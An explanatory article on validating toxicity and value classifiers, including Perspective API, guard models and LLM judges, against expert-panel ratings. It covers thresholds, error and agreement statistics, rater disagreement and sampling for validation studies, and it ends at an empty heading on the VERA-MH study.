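# Validating Toxicity and Value Classifiers Against Expert Ratings

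## What toxicity and value classifiers measure

A toxicity classifier automatically labels or scores a piece of text for how rude, hateful or harmful it is. A value classifier does the same for the values a text expresses, such as honesty or respect for authority. News sites adopted toxicity classifiers to help moderators sort reader comments, and social scientists then used them to study political speech. AI developers now run both kinds on the outputs of language models, which are too numerous for people to read. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 223 papers that had used the toxicity classifier Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

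Researchers usually report the results as a rate, such as 2% of a model's replies being toxic. The rate depends on both the model and the classifier, and nobody can tell from the rate alone how much each contributed. To find out, researchers give some of the same texts to an expert panel, people with relevant training or experience who rate the texts under a shared rubric. The panel's ratings yield a reference label for each text, which the researchers compare with the classifier's output.

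### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of classifier still in wide use is the trained scorer, a fairly small model trained on many texts that people have rated. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw built it. Crowd workers rated comments, some of them from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label and trained a neural network to predict it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a later version, a single network that can handle many languages because it works on raw characters. A user submits text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity and, on request, scores for attributes such as insult, profanity and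 threat. The definition of "toxic" is fixed in the model's weights, so users can't substitute their own.

Anyone can download an open-weight guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma, and keep a fixed copy. The user defines what counts as a violation in a written policy, and the model checks a message or conversation against that policy and returns a verdict, in effect safe or unsafe. Two teams that run the same model under different policies are therefore measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues consider such models an improvement on Perspective, but they point out that the choice of definition passes to whoever writes the policy, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked model versions.

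An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model instructed to rate text using a rubric. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used one to score about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. Their prompt gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, a scale from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), with example phrases and ten decision rules. Under those rules, "The policy failed" scores 0 and "The minister is incompetent" scores 2. A tweet that quotes abuse in order to condemn it usually scores 0. When the choice between two scores is unclear, the rules require the lower one, which biases the ratings by design towards underrating incivility. GPT-4.1 received only the text, without the author's name or party, and returned one whole number per tweet.

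Whichever kind of classifier produces the score, someone has to choose the threshold at which a text counts as toxic. That choice can change the reported share of toxic texts more than anything in the texts does. Törnberg and Chueri counted a tweet as severely uncivil at a score of 2 or more, which included about 5% of tweets. At a score of 1 or more, the share is about 22% for the same politicians and scores.

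With a continuous score, the choice is less visible, and researchers make it with varying care. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) tuned Perspective's threshold against crowd workers' labels for 3,000 randomly chosen tweets. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify, an open-source toxicity scorer, with a threshold of 0.82 chosen after manual annotation of posts; 0.8% of American legislators' tweets scored above it. Many studies choose their thresholds less carefully. Hartmann and colleagues describe ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7, which authors often don't report. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a toxicity rate is hard to interpret without its threshold.

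### From a contested idea to a number

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Social scientists describe measurement as a chain from concept to construct to instrument, and Hartmann and colleagues use this chain to evaluate Perspective. A concept is a broad notion that people argue about, a construct is an explicit definition of what someone intends to measure, and an instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers. Moving from one stage to the next involves choices, and either step can introduce a mismatch.

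Toxicity is a contested concept. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random online comment toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+. The related concept of incivility is also contested. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026), a survey experiment in the United States, argues that incivility is only ever a perception, which shifts with context. Even if that claim is too strong, a usable definition has to say whose perception counts.

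Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to drive someone out of the conversation. A comment has to meet both conditions. The second is a prediction about how readers behave, and Hartmann and colleagues think it is a poor one. They cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The same insult can make one reader leave and another keep scrolling, so its effect depends partly on the reader, but the construct treats that effect as a property of the text.

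The crowd workers who labeled the training comments were given a broader definition of toxicity than the public one. Rieder and Skop quote their instructions, which asked for comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The public definition requires both conditions, while the instructions required only one. A crude joke that bothered nobody would therefore count as toxic under the instructions but not under the public definition. Because the model learned from the workers' labels, it learned the broader definition.

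The workers also rated each comment without its conversation, and Perspective scores text the same way, so an insult between friends gets the same score as the identical words sent to a stranger. This is a problem for scoring chatbot outputs, because a reply like "Yes, that would work" is harmless or alarming depending on the question before it. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation, so harmful advice in the fourth paragraph of a long reply would not have been scored.

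Jigsaw's documentation presents the score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop stress that it does not express severity, so a comment at 0.9 is not necessarily more severe than one at 0.6. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, and almost no real collection of text has that balance.

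A score calibrated on an evenly split set overstates the probability of toxicity when toxic texts are rarer. Suppose the score is exactly right for the balanced set, so that seven in ten texts scoring 0.7 there are toxic. Because toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common in that set, a score of 0.7 is evidence of 7 to 3 in favour of "toxic". If only 4% of a model's outputs are toxic, the starting odds are 4 to 96. The same evidence changes those odds to 28 to 288, so an output scoring 0.7 has about a 9% probability of being toxic. This calculation makes the generous assumption that the model's toxic and non-toxic outputs resemble those in the balanced set.

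Perspective has other problems, including unannounced retraining and uneven treatment of dialects and languages. Its last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It remains the most useful example because outsiders know so much about how Jigsaw made it. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that it was worse than closed competitors that nobody can inspect.

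### Counting the errors

To say how far an instrument falls short, researchers sort its decisions by whether the panel agrees. Take an invented case. A language model has produced 10,000 outputs, and an expert panel, if it had time to rate them all, would judge 400 of them harmful. That share, 4%, is the expert-judged rate. A classifier goes through the same outputs with these results:

| | Panel: harmful | Panel: harmless | Total |
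|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Classifier does not flag | 80 | 9,120 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of expert-positive outputs that the classifier flags (320 of 400, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of expert-negative outputs that it does not flag (9,120 of 9,600, or 0.95). The apparent rate is the share of all outputs that it flags (800 of 10,000, or 8%), which is double the expert-judged rate of 4%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are expert-positive (320 of 800, or 40%).

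These figures may surprise a reader who thinks of 95% specificity as good. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1, so a small error rate among the harmless produces more flags than a high success rate among the harmful. In symbols, with π for the expert-judged rate:

apparent rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

= 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.032 + 0.048 = 0.08

Collecting the terms in π gives apparent rate = 0.05 + 0.75 × π. A model that never produced anything harmful would therefore still get an apparent rate of 5%. The 0.75 is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is the fraction of any real difference in π that appears in the apparent rate. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, in which case its flags carry no information.

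Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how common harm is. If half the outputs in the test set were harmful, this classifier's precision would rise from 40% to 94%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Developers often build balanced test sets because harmful examples are otherwise scarce, but the precision they report from these sets is a poor guide to what share of the flags users see will be correct.

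### Perspective on congressional tweets

Many studies of political incivility have used Perspective's toxicity score as their measure, assuming that toxicity and incivility are similar enough. Hartmann and colleagues report that Gervais, Dye and Chin tested this assumption in 2025 by comparing Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coders' judgements of incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

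F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the single most obvious case. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that precision and sensitivity are both a third, or that the classifier catches 80% of the uncivil tweets but about four in five of its flags are wrong. No threshold produced an F1 above 0.33.

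This finding is consistent with an earlier one from *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), which compared Perspective scores with people's ratings of American news programmes. The correlation was 0.51 for segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective failed to detect the snide remarks typical of MSNBC and scored PBS, a public broadcaster, as more uncivil than MSNBC.

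Neither test shows that Perspective is bad at detecting what Jigsaw trained it to detect. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* cites a report that the original model was as accurate as three annotators combined. But Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity benchmarks mostly take their labels from the annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data, so a good score shows that a model reproduces that scheme's labels. The congressional result concerns whether Perspective's training target covers political contempt. A politician can express contempt without crude language, and a model trained on crowd workers' reactions to web comments is unlikely to have learned to detect it.

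An LLM judge with a rubric for incivility should do better, and the figures from Törnberg and Chueri suggest that it does, though it is hard to say by how much. Measured against four trained coders who did not see the model's scores, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 0.65 for severe incivility, for an F1 of 0.73. This is not comparable with 0.33 because the tweets and definitions differ. Törnberg and Chueri also drew 900 of their 1,200 test tweets from the two scores on either side of the threshold, where mistakes are most likely but severe incivility is also far more common than in the full collection. F1 depends on how common the harmful cases are, because precision does. The same invented classifier above has an F1 of 0.53 when 4% of outputs are harmful and 0.86 when half are.

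### Three claims that need different evidence

People use classifier scores to support three sorts of statement, and an instrument can be good enough for one and useless for another.

The most direct claim is that a particular text is toxic. For this claim, what matters is the classifier's precision at the actual rate of harm. In the running example, most flags are wrong, so a flag alone is not enough reason to discipline a user or publish an example of model misbehaviour. The same classifier is quite reliable when it does not flag a text, since the panel would agree with 9,120 of its 9,200 non-flags, or 99%.

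A claim about a model's rate can be correct even when many individual labels are wrong, because false alarms and misses offset each other. If the two were equal in number, the apparent rate would be exactly right. In the example, there are 480 false alarms and only 80 misses, so the apparent rate is double the true one. Supporting a claim about a rate requires estimates of the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on outputs like the ones in question. Agreement between classifiers can't replace these estimates, and it is often low. When Törnberg and Chueri rescored their whole collection with a second, openly available classifier, it labeled 8.0% of tweets severely uncivil, compared with 5.1% for GPT-4.1.

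A classifier with large errors can still support a claim that a rate has changed, as long as its error rates stay the same between measurements. The example classifier's 5% floor is in both measurements, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The measured difference is still smaller than the expert-judged one. If the expert-judged rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the apparent rate would go from 8% to 11%. A change in the classifier's error rates between the two measurements would undermine the claim, because the apparent rate could then rise or fall while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

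Törnberg and Chueri used Perspective as a second check on which parties are more uncivil, and populist and opposition parties again scored higher. They did not use it to measure the trend over time, because Jigsaw had retrained the model during the period. For their main result, a rise in severe incivility from about 2.7% of tweets in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022, they scored every year's tweets in a single run with one fixed version of GPT-4.1, so the classifier could not have changed between years. Their second classifier also found a rise, though a smaller one, but it was trained partly on GPT-4.1's labels and may make the same errors. Politicians' language may still have drifted towards phrasing that GPT-4.1 catches more easily. Törnberg and Chueri concede that they cannot prove the errors were even across party, country and time. Human ratings broken down by year would test whether they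 were even over time.

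## How expert panels produce a reference label

When researchers calculate a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they treat the panel's labels as correct. Careless labeling can therefore make a good classifier look inaccurate, and when the panel makes the same mistakes as the classifier, those mistakes are counted as correct answers. Before trusting the comparison, a reader needs to know who the raters were, what rubric they used, what they could see while rating, and how the researchers combined the ratings into one label.

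### Choosing the raters

Who counts as an expert depends on the rubric. Judging whether advice about stopping a medicine is dangerous requires a clinician. Checking outputs against a company's content policy requires people who know that policy well, even if they have no other qualification. Linguists can recognise sarcasm and words that are insults in one dialect but harmless in another. Members of a targeted group may know coded insults that other panellists would miss.

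The choice of panelists can affect the result. Kumar and colleagues found a link between having been harassed and calling comments toxic, so two equally careful panels could report different rates for the same model if more members of one had been harassed.

Experts aren't always better than crowd workers. According to James's *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, Snow and colleagues found in 2008 that pooled labels from non-experts could be valuable. Pooled labels can be highly reliable for general tasks such as judging sentiment, while legal text often needs specialists. James also warns that a uniform group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share. A mixed group or a crowd is noisier but better suited to contested notions such as offensiveness, on which a psychiatrist, for example, has no special authority.

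### From rubric to independent ratings

A rubric has to settle the cases that raters would otherwise settle for themselves. A ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether raters should flag a reply that quotes a slur in order to explain it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives that example and also reports a more basic problem in DICES, a public data set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had written.

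How much text raters judge at once also affects how well they agree. For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by language models. Each physician rated half of their assigned answers as a whole and the other half sentence by sentence. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, rating by sentence raised agreement about correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 but lowered agreement about relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks was low with both methods. A factual error is usually in one sentence, whereas relevance depends on the whole answer, and a missing warning isn't in any sentence.

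Training then shows whether the raters understand the rubric. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot rounds, in which physicians had to explain any ratings that differed widely from the others'. They also gave the physicians a codebook of definitions and real examples to consult throughout, and shuffled the order of the questions so that fatigue wouldn't always affect the same ones.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a text, since someone who distrusts a company may mark its model down. They also shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, which may influence their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. Workers adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and the language model's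 measured performance rose when it was scored against labels made with its help. Workers with suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident. Checks of basic understanding wouldn't have caught the problem, because these workers did not fail them significantly more or less often. Trained experts may resist suggestion better than crowd workers do, but hiding the verdict from them has no drawback.

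The raters should also finish their ratings before they discuss them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, two annotators worked separately, then discussed their differences and settled on one label. The study's agreement figures come from before the discussion. Figures from afterwards would not have measured how well the annotators agreed independently.

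### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of texts on which two raters give the same label, looks high whenever one label is common. Two people who each called 7 of 100 responses harmful at random would still agree on about 87 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater labels a share p₁ of the texts harmful and the other labels a share p₂ harmful, then P_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

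Suppose that two experts rate 100 responses and agree on 94. Kappa depends heavily on how many they call harmful:

| | Each calls 7 harmful | Each calls 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 4 | 47 |
| Only one says harmful | 6 | 6 |
| Both say harmless | 90 | 47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

If two experts agree on 94% of items and each applies the label to 7% of them, chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. That leaves little room for the experts to do better than chance, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.54. If they still agree on 94% of items but each applies the label to 50%, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

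Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this effect a paradox and regard the low kappa as biased. If one expert calls all 100 responses harmless and the other calls 97 harmless, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 97%, so kappa is zero. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, kappa was 0.000 in some subsets for this reason, although the annotators nearly always agreed.

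Researchers therefore sometimes report Gwet's AC1 as well. It uses the same formula but a different estimate of chance agreement, 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of texts that the raters call harmful. This estimate is based on the idea that raters guess on only some of the texts, and on fewer when one label dominates. If each rater calls 7 texts harmful, chance agreement is only 0.13, and AC1 is 0.93.

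AC1 is a different measure from kappa, not a corrected version of it. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's objection that switching to AC1 changes the underlying model of chance. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the verbal grades used for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't carry over to AC1. However, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* applies those grades to both measures. For one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, the same diagnoses showed "moderate" agreement with a kappa of 0.565 and "substantial" agreement with an AC1 of 0.757.

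In the invented example, the lower number is more informative for anyone interested in harm. The two experts agreed on only four of the ten responses that at least one of them called harmful. The 0.93 mostly reflects their agreement on the other 90. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) helpfully reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures. Publishing the counts would be better still, since readers could then calculate whichever statistic they preferred. Without knowing how often each label occurred, they can't calculate a kappa from a percentage such as the 71 to 77% agreement that OpenAI reported among its clinical experts.

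Cohen's kappa handles only two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, copes with missing ratings, and can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example where each expert rates 7 texts as harmful, the experts disagree on 6% of texts, while two ratings drawn at random from all 200 would differ 13.1% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.060 / 0.131 = 0.54, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

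Whether a kappa of 0.54 is good enough depends on the standard used. It is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's widely used scale. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their boundaries were arbitrary. Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67. The estimate is also very uncertain because there were 100 responses and few were harmful. A 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

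High agreement also doesn't show that the raters are measuring the right thing. For example, two doctors can agree perfectly about which patients have a fever without knowing what disease any of them has.

### Combining the ratings

Majority vote is the usual way to turn several ratings into one label. Suppose each text has a correct label and three raters each independently find it 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

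The gain from a majority vote depends on the raters making mistakes on different texts, but experts with the same training or theory of harm tend to make them on the same texts. If half of each rater's errors are shared, so that all three are wrong together on 5% of texts, the majority is right only about 94% of the time. Adding more raters with the same background could not raise it above 95%.

Other rules give different rates from identical ratings. Suppose all three raters call 3 of 100 responses harmful, exactly two call another 2 harmful, and only one calls another 5 harmful. The expert-judged rate is 3% if the label requires unanimity, 5% under majority vote and 10% if one rater is enough. A developer worried about suicide might reasonably choose the last rule, but the resulting rate wouldn't be comparable with one from a majority vote. Some panels discuss their disagreements until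 they reach a consensus, which can correct an oversight but can also let the most confident rater decide the label.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, January 2026) describes a study that took most of these precautions and still got poor agreement. The researchers wrote 90 messages of the kind that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists rated every reply on eight five-point scales, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and recommended professional help. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through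 the rubric together and practising on other examples. They then rated the replies independently, without knowing which model had written which.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters or random error. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Under a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.203 to 0.209 and was again lowest for boundaries.

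One of the three psychiatrists gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, while another used only 3, 4 and 5. When interviewed, the stricter one wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude from differences like this that the three were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that the average of their ratings reflects nobody's judgement. They doubt that more discussion beforehand would have helped, because it might have produced conformity and they see no correct answer for it to uncover.

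The rubric may have caused more of the disagreement among the psychiatrists than the paper suggests. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines giving no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. No score describes a reply that gives no disclaimer but doesn't overstep, so each psychiatrist had to decide which part of the description mattered more.

The replies were also fairly similar in quality. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm were all between 3.9 and 4.8, where 5 means no foreseeable harm. An intraclass correlation falls when the items differ little, much as kappa falls when harmful texts are rare. Because no psychiatrist rated any reply twice, the study can't show how consistent each one was over time. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

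Raters also disagreed more on dangerous subjects. Their average deviation was 0.598 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The gap is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

Psychiatrists have trouble agreeing on diagnoses as well as on chatbot ratings. Researchers tested the fifth edition of the DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, in field trials at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any previous diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a version of kappa for 23 diagnoses. It was at least 0.40, which the researchers classed as good, for 14 of them and below 0.20 for three. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.28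 for major depression and about 0 for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression. Jafari and colleagues give the range as 0.20 to 0.78, which leaves out the three diagnoses below 0.20.

*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports that the low figures, particularly for depression, drew criticism. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published alongside the trials, called the findings mixed. The researchers had expected lower agreement than in the previous edition's trials, which used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians.

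The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because making a yes-or-no diagnosis after an interview is a different task from scoring a paragraph out of five. But the field trials show that clinicians from one profession can agree well on one question and badly on another. Agreement also varied by site, with a kappa for bipolar I disorder of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. Clinicians who rated chatbot conversations for VERA-MH, an evaluation of how safely chatbots handle suicide risk, agreed much better than Jafari's three psychiatrists. A panel's reliability on one rubric is therefore weak evidence about its reliability on another.

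### Error or real difference

The traditional view is that each text has one correct label and that disagreement is error, which clearer instructions, better training and more raters can reduce. Some evidence supports this. The physicians agreed more about correctness once they judged single sentences, and the DICES raters who were judging the user's words had misunderstood the task.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, traces how researchers' views of disagreement between raters have changed. Aroyo and Welty argued in the 2010s that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the text. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings. Plank later called such disagreement "human label variation". Perspectivists go further by seeking to preserve differing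 opinions instead of reducing them to a single label.

Researchers can distinguish carelessness from a considered view by showing the same rater the same text again some weeks later. A careless rater will often change their answer, while one with a considered view will usually repeat it. Studies seldom collect enough repeat ratings to check this. Bologna and colleagues repeated only six question-and-answer pairs per physician, too few for a firm result.

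Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement about safety, each with its own remedy. Raters who misunderstand the task need training, a vague policy needs rewriting, and differences in raters' values call for deliberation about how to include those values. To find out which cause applied in the DICES dataset, they fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels, showing which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe. They compared these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

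Raters' backgrounds also affected their ratings. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more accepting. Most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had judged safe, and a majority label omits those objections. With only 350 conversations and many comparisons between groups, any single difference is better treated as an illustration than as a finding about a generation.

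Sorting disagreements by cause requires judgement. *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set of toxic comments in context, sorts the disagreements it examines into categories such as error and difference in perspective, with a separate category for those that couldn't be placed. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vagueness and conflicting values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a policy can mean choosing between values. The psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers is an example. A rubric that required every reply to say "I am an AI" would have brought their scores much closer together, but only because the rubric's author had already settled the dispute.

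### Keeping the spread of ratings

A majority vote gives the same label to a text that two of three experts called harmful and a text that all three did. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, agreement between raters on a four-level severity scale was so low (alpha = 0.09) that a majority label would hide a lot of disagreement. The alternative is to keep the share of raters who chose each label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of such methods, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe a shift from predicting the consensus towards modelling the disagreement.

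A classifier can then be scored on how well it predicts the split among raters. The Learning with Disagreements competitions do this partly with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and observed shares. If 60% of raters call a text harmful and 40% call it harmless, a classifier that predicts 90% and 10% is off by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Under majority voting, the same prediction would count as correct.

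Even the full distribution can mislead if the form forces raters to choose one answer. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable still has to pick one. An LLM judge that could also give either label may pick the other, and the mismatch then counts as an error by the judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

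Estimating a distribution takes many raters, however. Three experts can only produce shares of 0, a third, two thirds or 1, and few projects can afford 123 psychiatrists. Anyone reporting a rate must also decide what share of raters has to judge a text harmful for it to count as harmful, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, and sending the most disputed cases for human review. They also published every psychiatrist's ratings, so anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it to the same 360 replies.

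## Comparing a classifier with the panel

Once a panel has produced reference labels, researchers can run the classifier on the same texts and count how often its labels differ from the panel's. The result can mislead if the labelled texts differ from those the classifier will score later. A single agreement figure may also look good while the classifier misses much of the harmful text.

### The steps of a validation study

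Researchers begin by sampling from the outputs they want to draw conclusions about. Suppose they take 500 at random from the 10,000 in the running example, and the proportions in the sample match those in the full set. The panel rates 20 outputs harmful, and the classifier flags 16 of them. It leaves 456 of the 480 harmless outputs unflagged. Sensitivity and specificity are correctly estimated at 80% and 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 58% to 92% because the estimate uses only the 20 harmful outputs. The interval for specificity is 93% to 97%.

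To find more harmful outputs, researchers often have the panel rate a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones. If the panel rates 250 of each, it will find about 100 harmful outputs among the flagged and about two among the unflagged. A plain count then puts sensitivity at 98%, which is far too high because the sample includes such a small share of the unflagged outputs. Each flagged output in the sample represents 3.2 in the full collection, while each unflagged one represents 36.8. Weighting the counts accordingly brings the estimate back to about 81%. This estimate is still unreliable, because finding four harmful outputs among the unflagged instead of two would have lowered it to 68%.

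The panel rates the sample without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and the researchers keep the classifier's model version, prompt and threshold fixed. If they change the prompt after seeing where the classifier disagrees with the panel, they need to test the revised classifier on fresh labelled texts, because they have partly fitted it to the old ones.

They then fill in the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct non-flags, and calculate sensitivity, specificity and a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. Each figure needs an interval that allows for clustering. Ratings from one conversation share a user and a subject, so ten of them carry less information than ten ratings from ten conversations. With m ratings per conversation and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

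1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For 450 ratings, five from each of 90 conversations, a correlation of 0.3 within conversations gives a design effect of 2.2, so the ratings are equivalent to about 205 independent ones.

Researchers usually calculate the confidence interval with a bootstrap. They draw whole conversations at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and recalculate the statistic from all the ratings in those conversations. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

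### High agreement with missed harm

In the running example, the classifier and the panel agree on 9,440 of the 10,000 outputs, or 94.4%. A classifier that never flagged anything would agree with the panel on 96% and miss all 400 harmful outputs.

Kappa exposes the classifier that never flags, which scores zero. But kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms: swapping their numbers leaves it unchanged. Compare the example classifier with a more cautious one that flags much less:

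| | Example classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 320 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| False alarms | 480 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.39 |

The two classifiers have nearly the same kappa and F1, although one catches twice as many harmful outputs as the other. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing LLM judges by J instead, because J is the fraction of a true difference that appears in the apparent rates. For two models with expert-judged rates of 4% and 8%, the cautious classifier would show a gap of only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 3 for the example classifier. J also doesn't depend on how common harm is, so a J measured on a balanced test set applies to real outputs if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. (Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity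 and specificity, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.)

*Balanced Accuracy* adds that a higher J gives a more reliable signal when comparing models, but this isn't always true when harm is rare. The cautious classifier raises few false alarms, so its apparent rate varies less from sample to sample. With 1,000 outputs from each model, the gap between the models would be about 2.3 standard errors with the example classifier and 2.1 with the cautious one, so the cautious classifier has nearly the same power with about half the J. But for someone trying to stop dangerous replies, it matters a great deal that the example classifier catches 320 and the cautious one 160. Publishing sensitivity and specificity separately lets readers judge a classifier for either use.

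### The VERA-MH study

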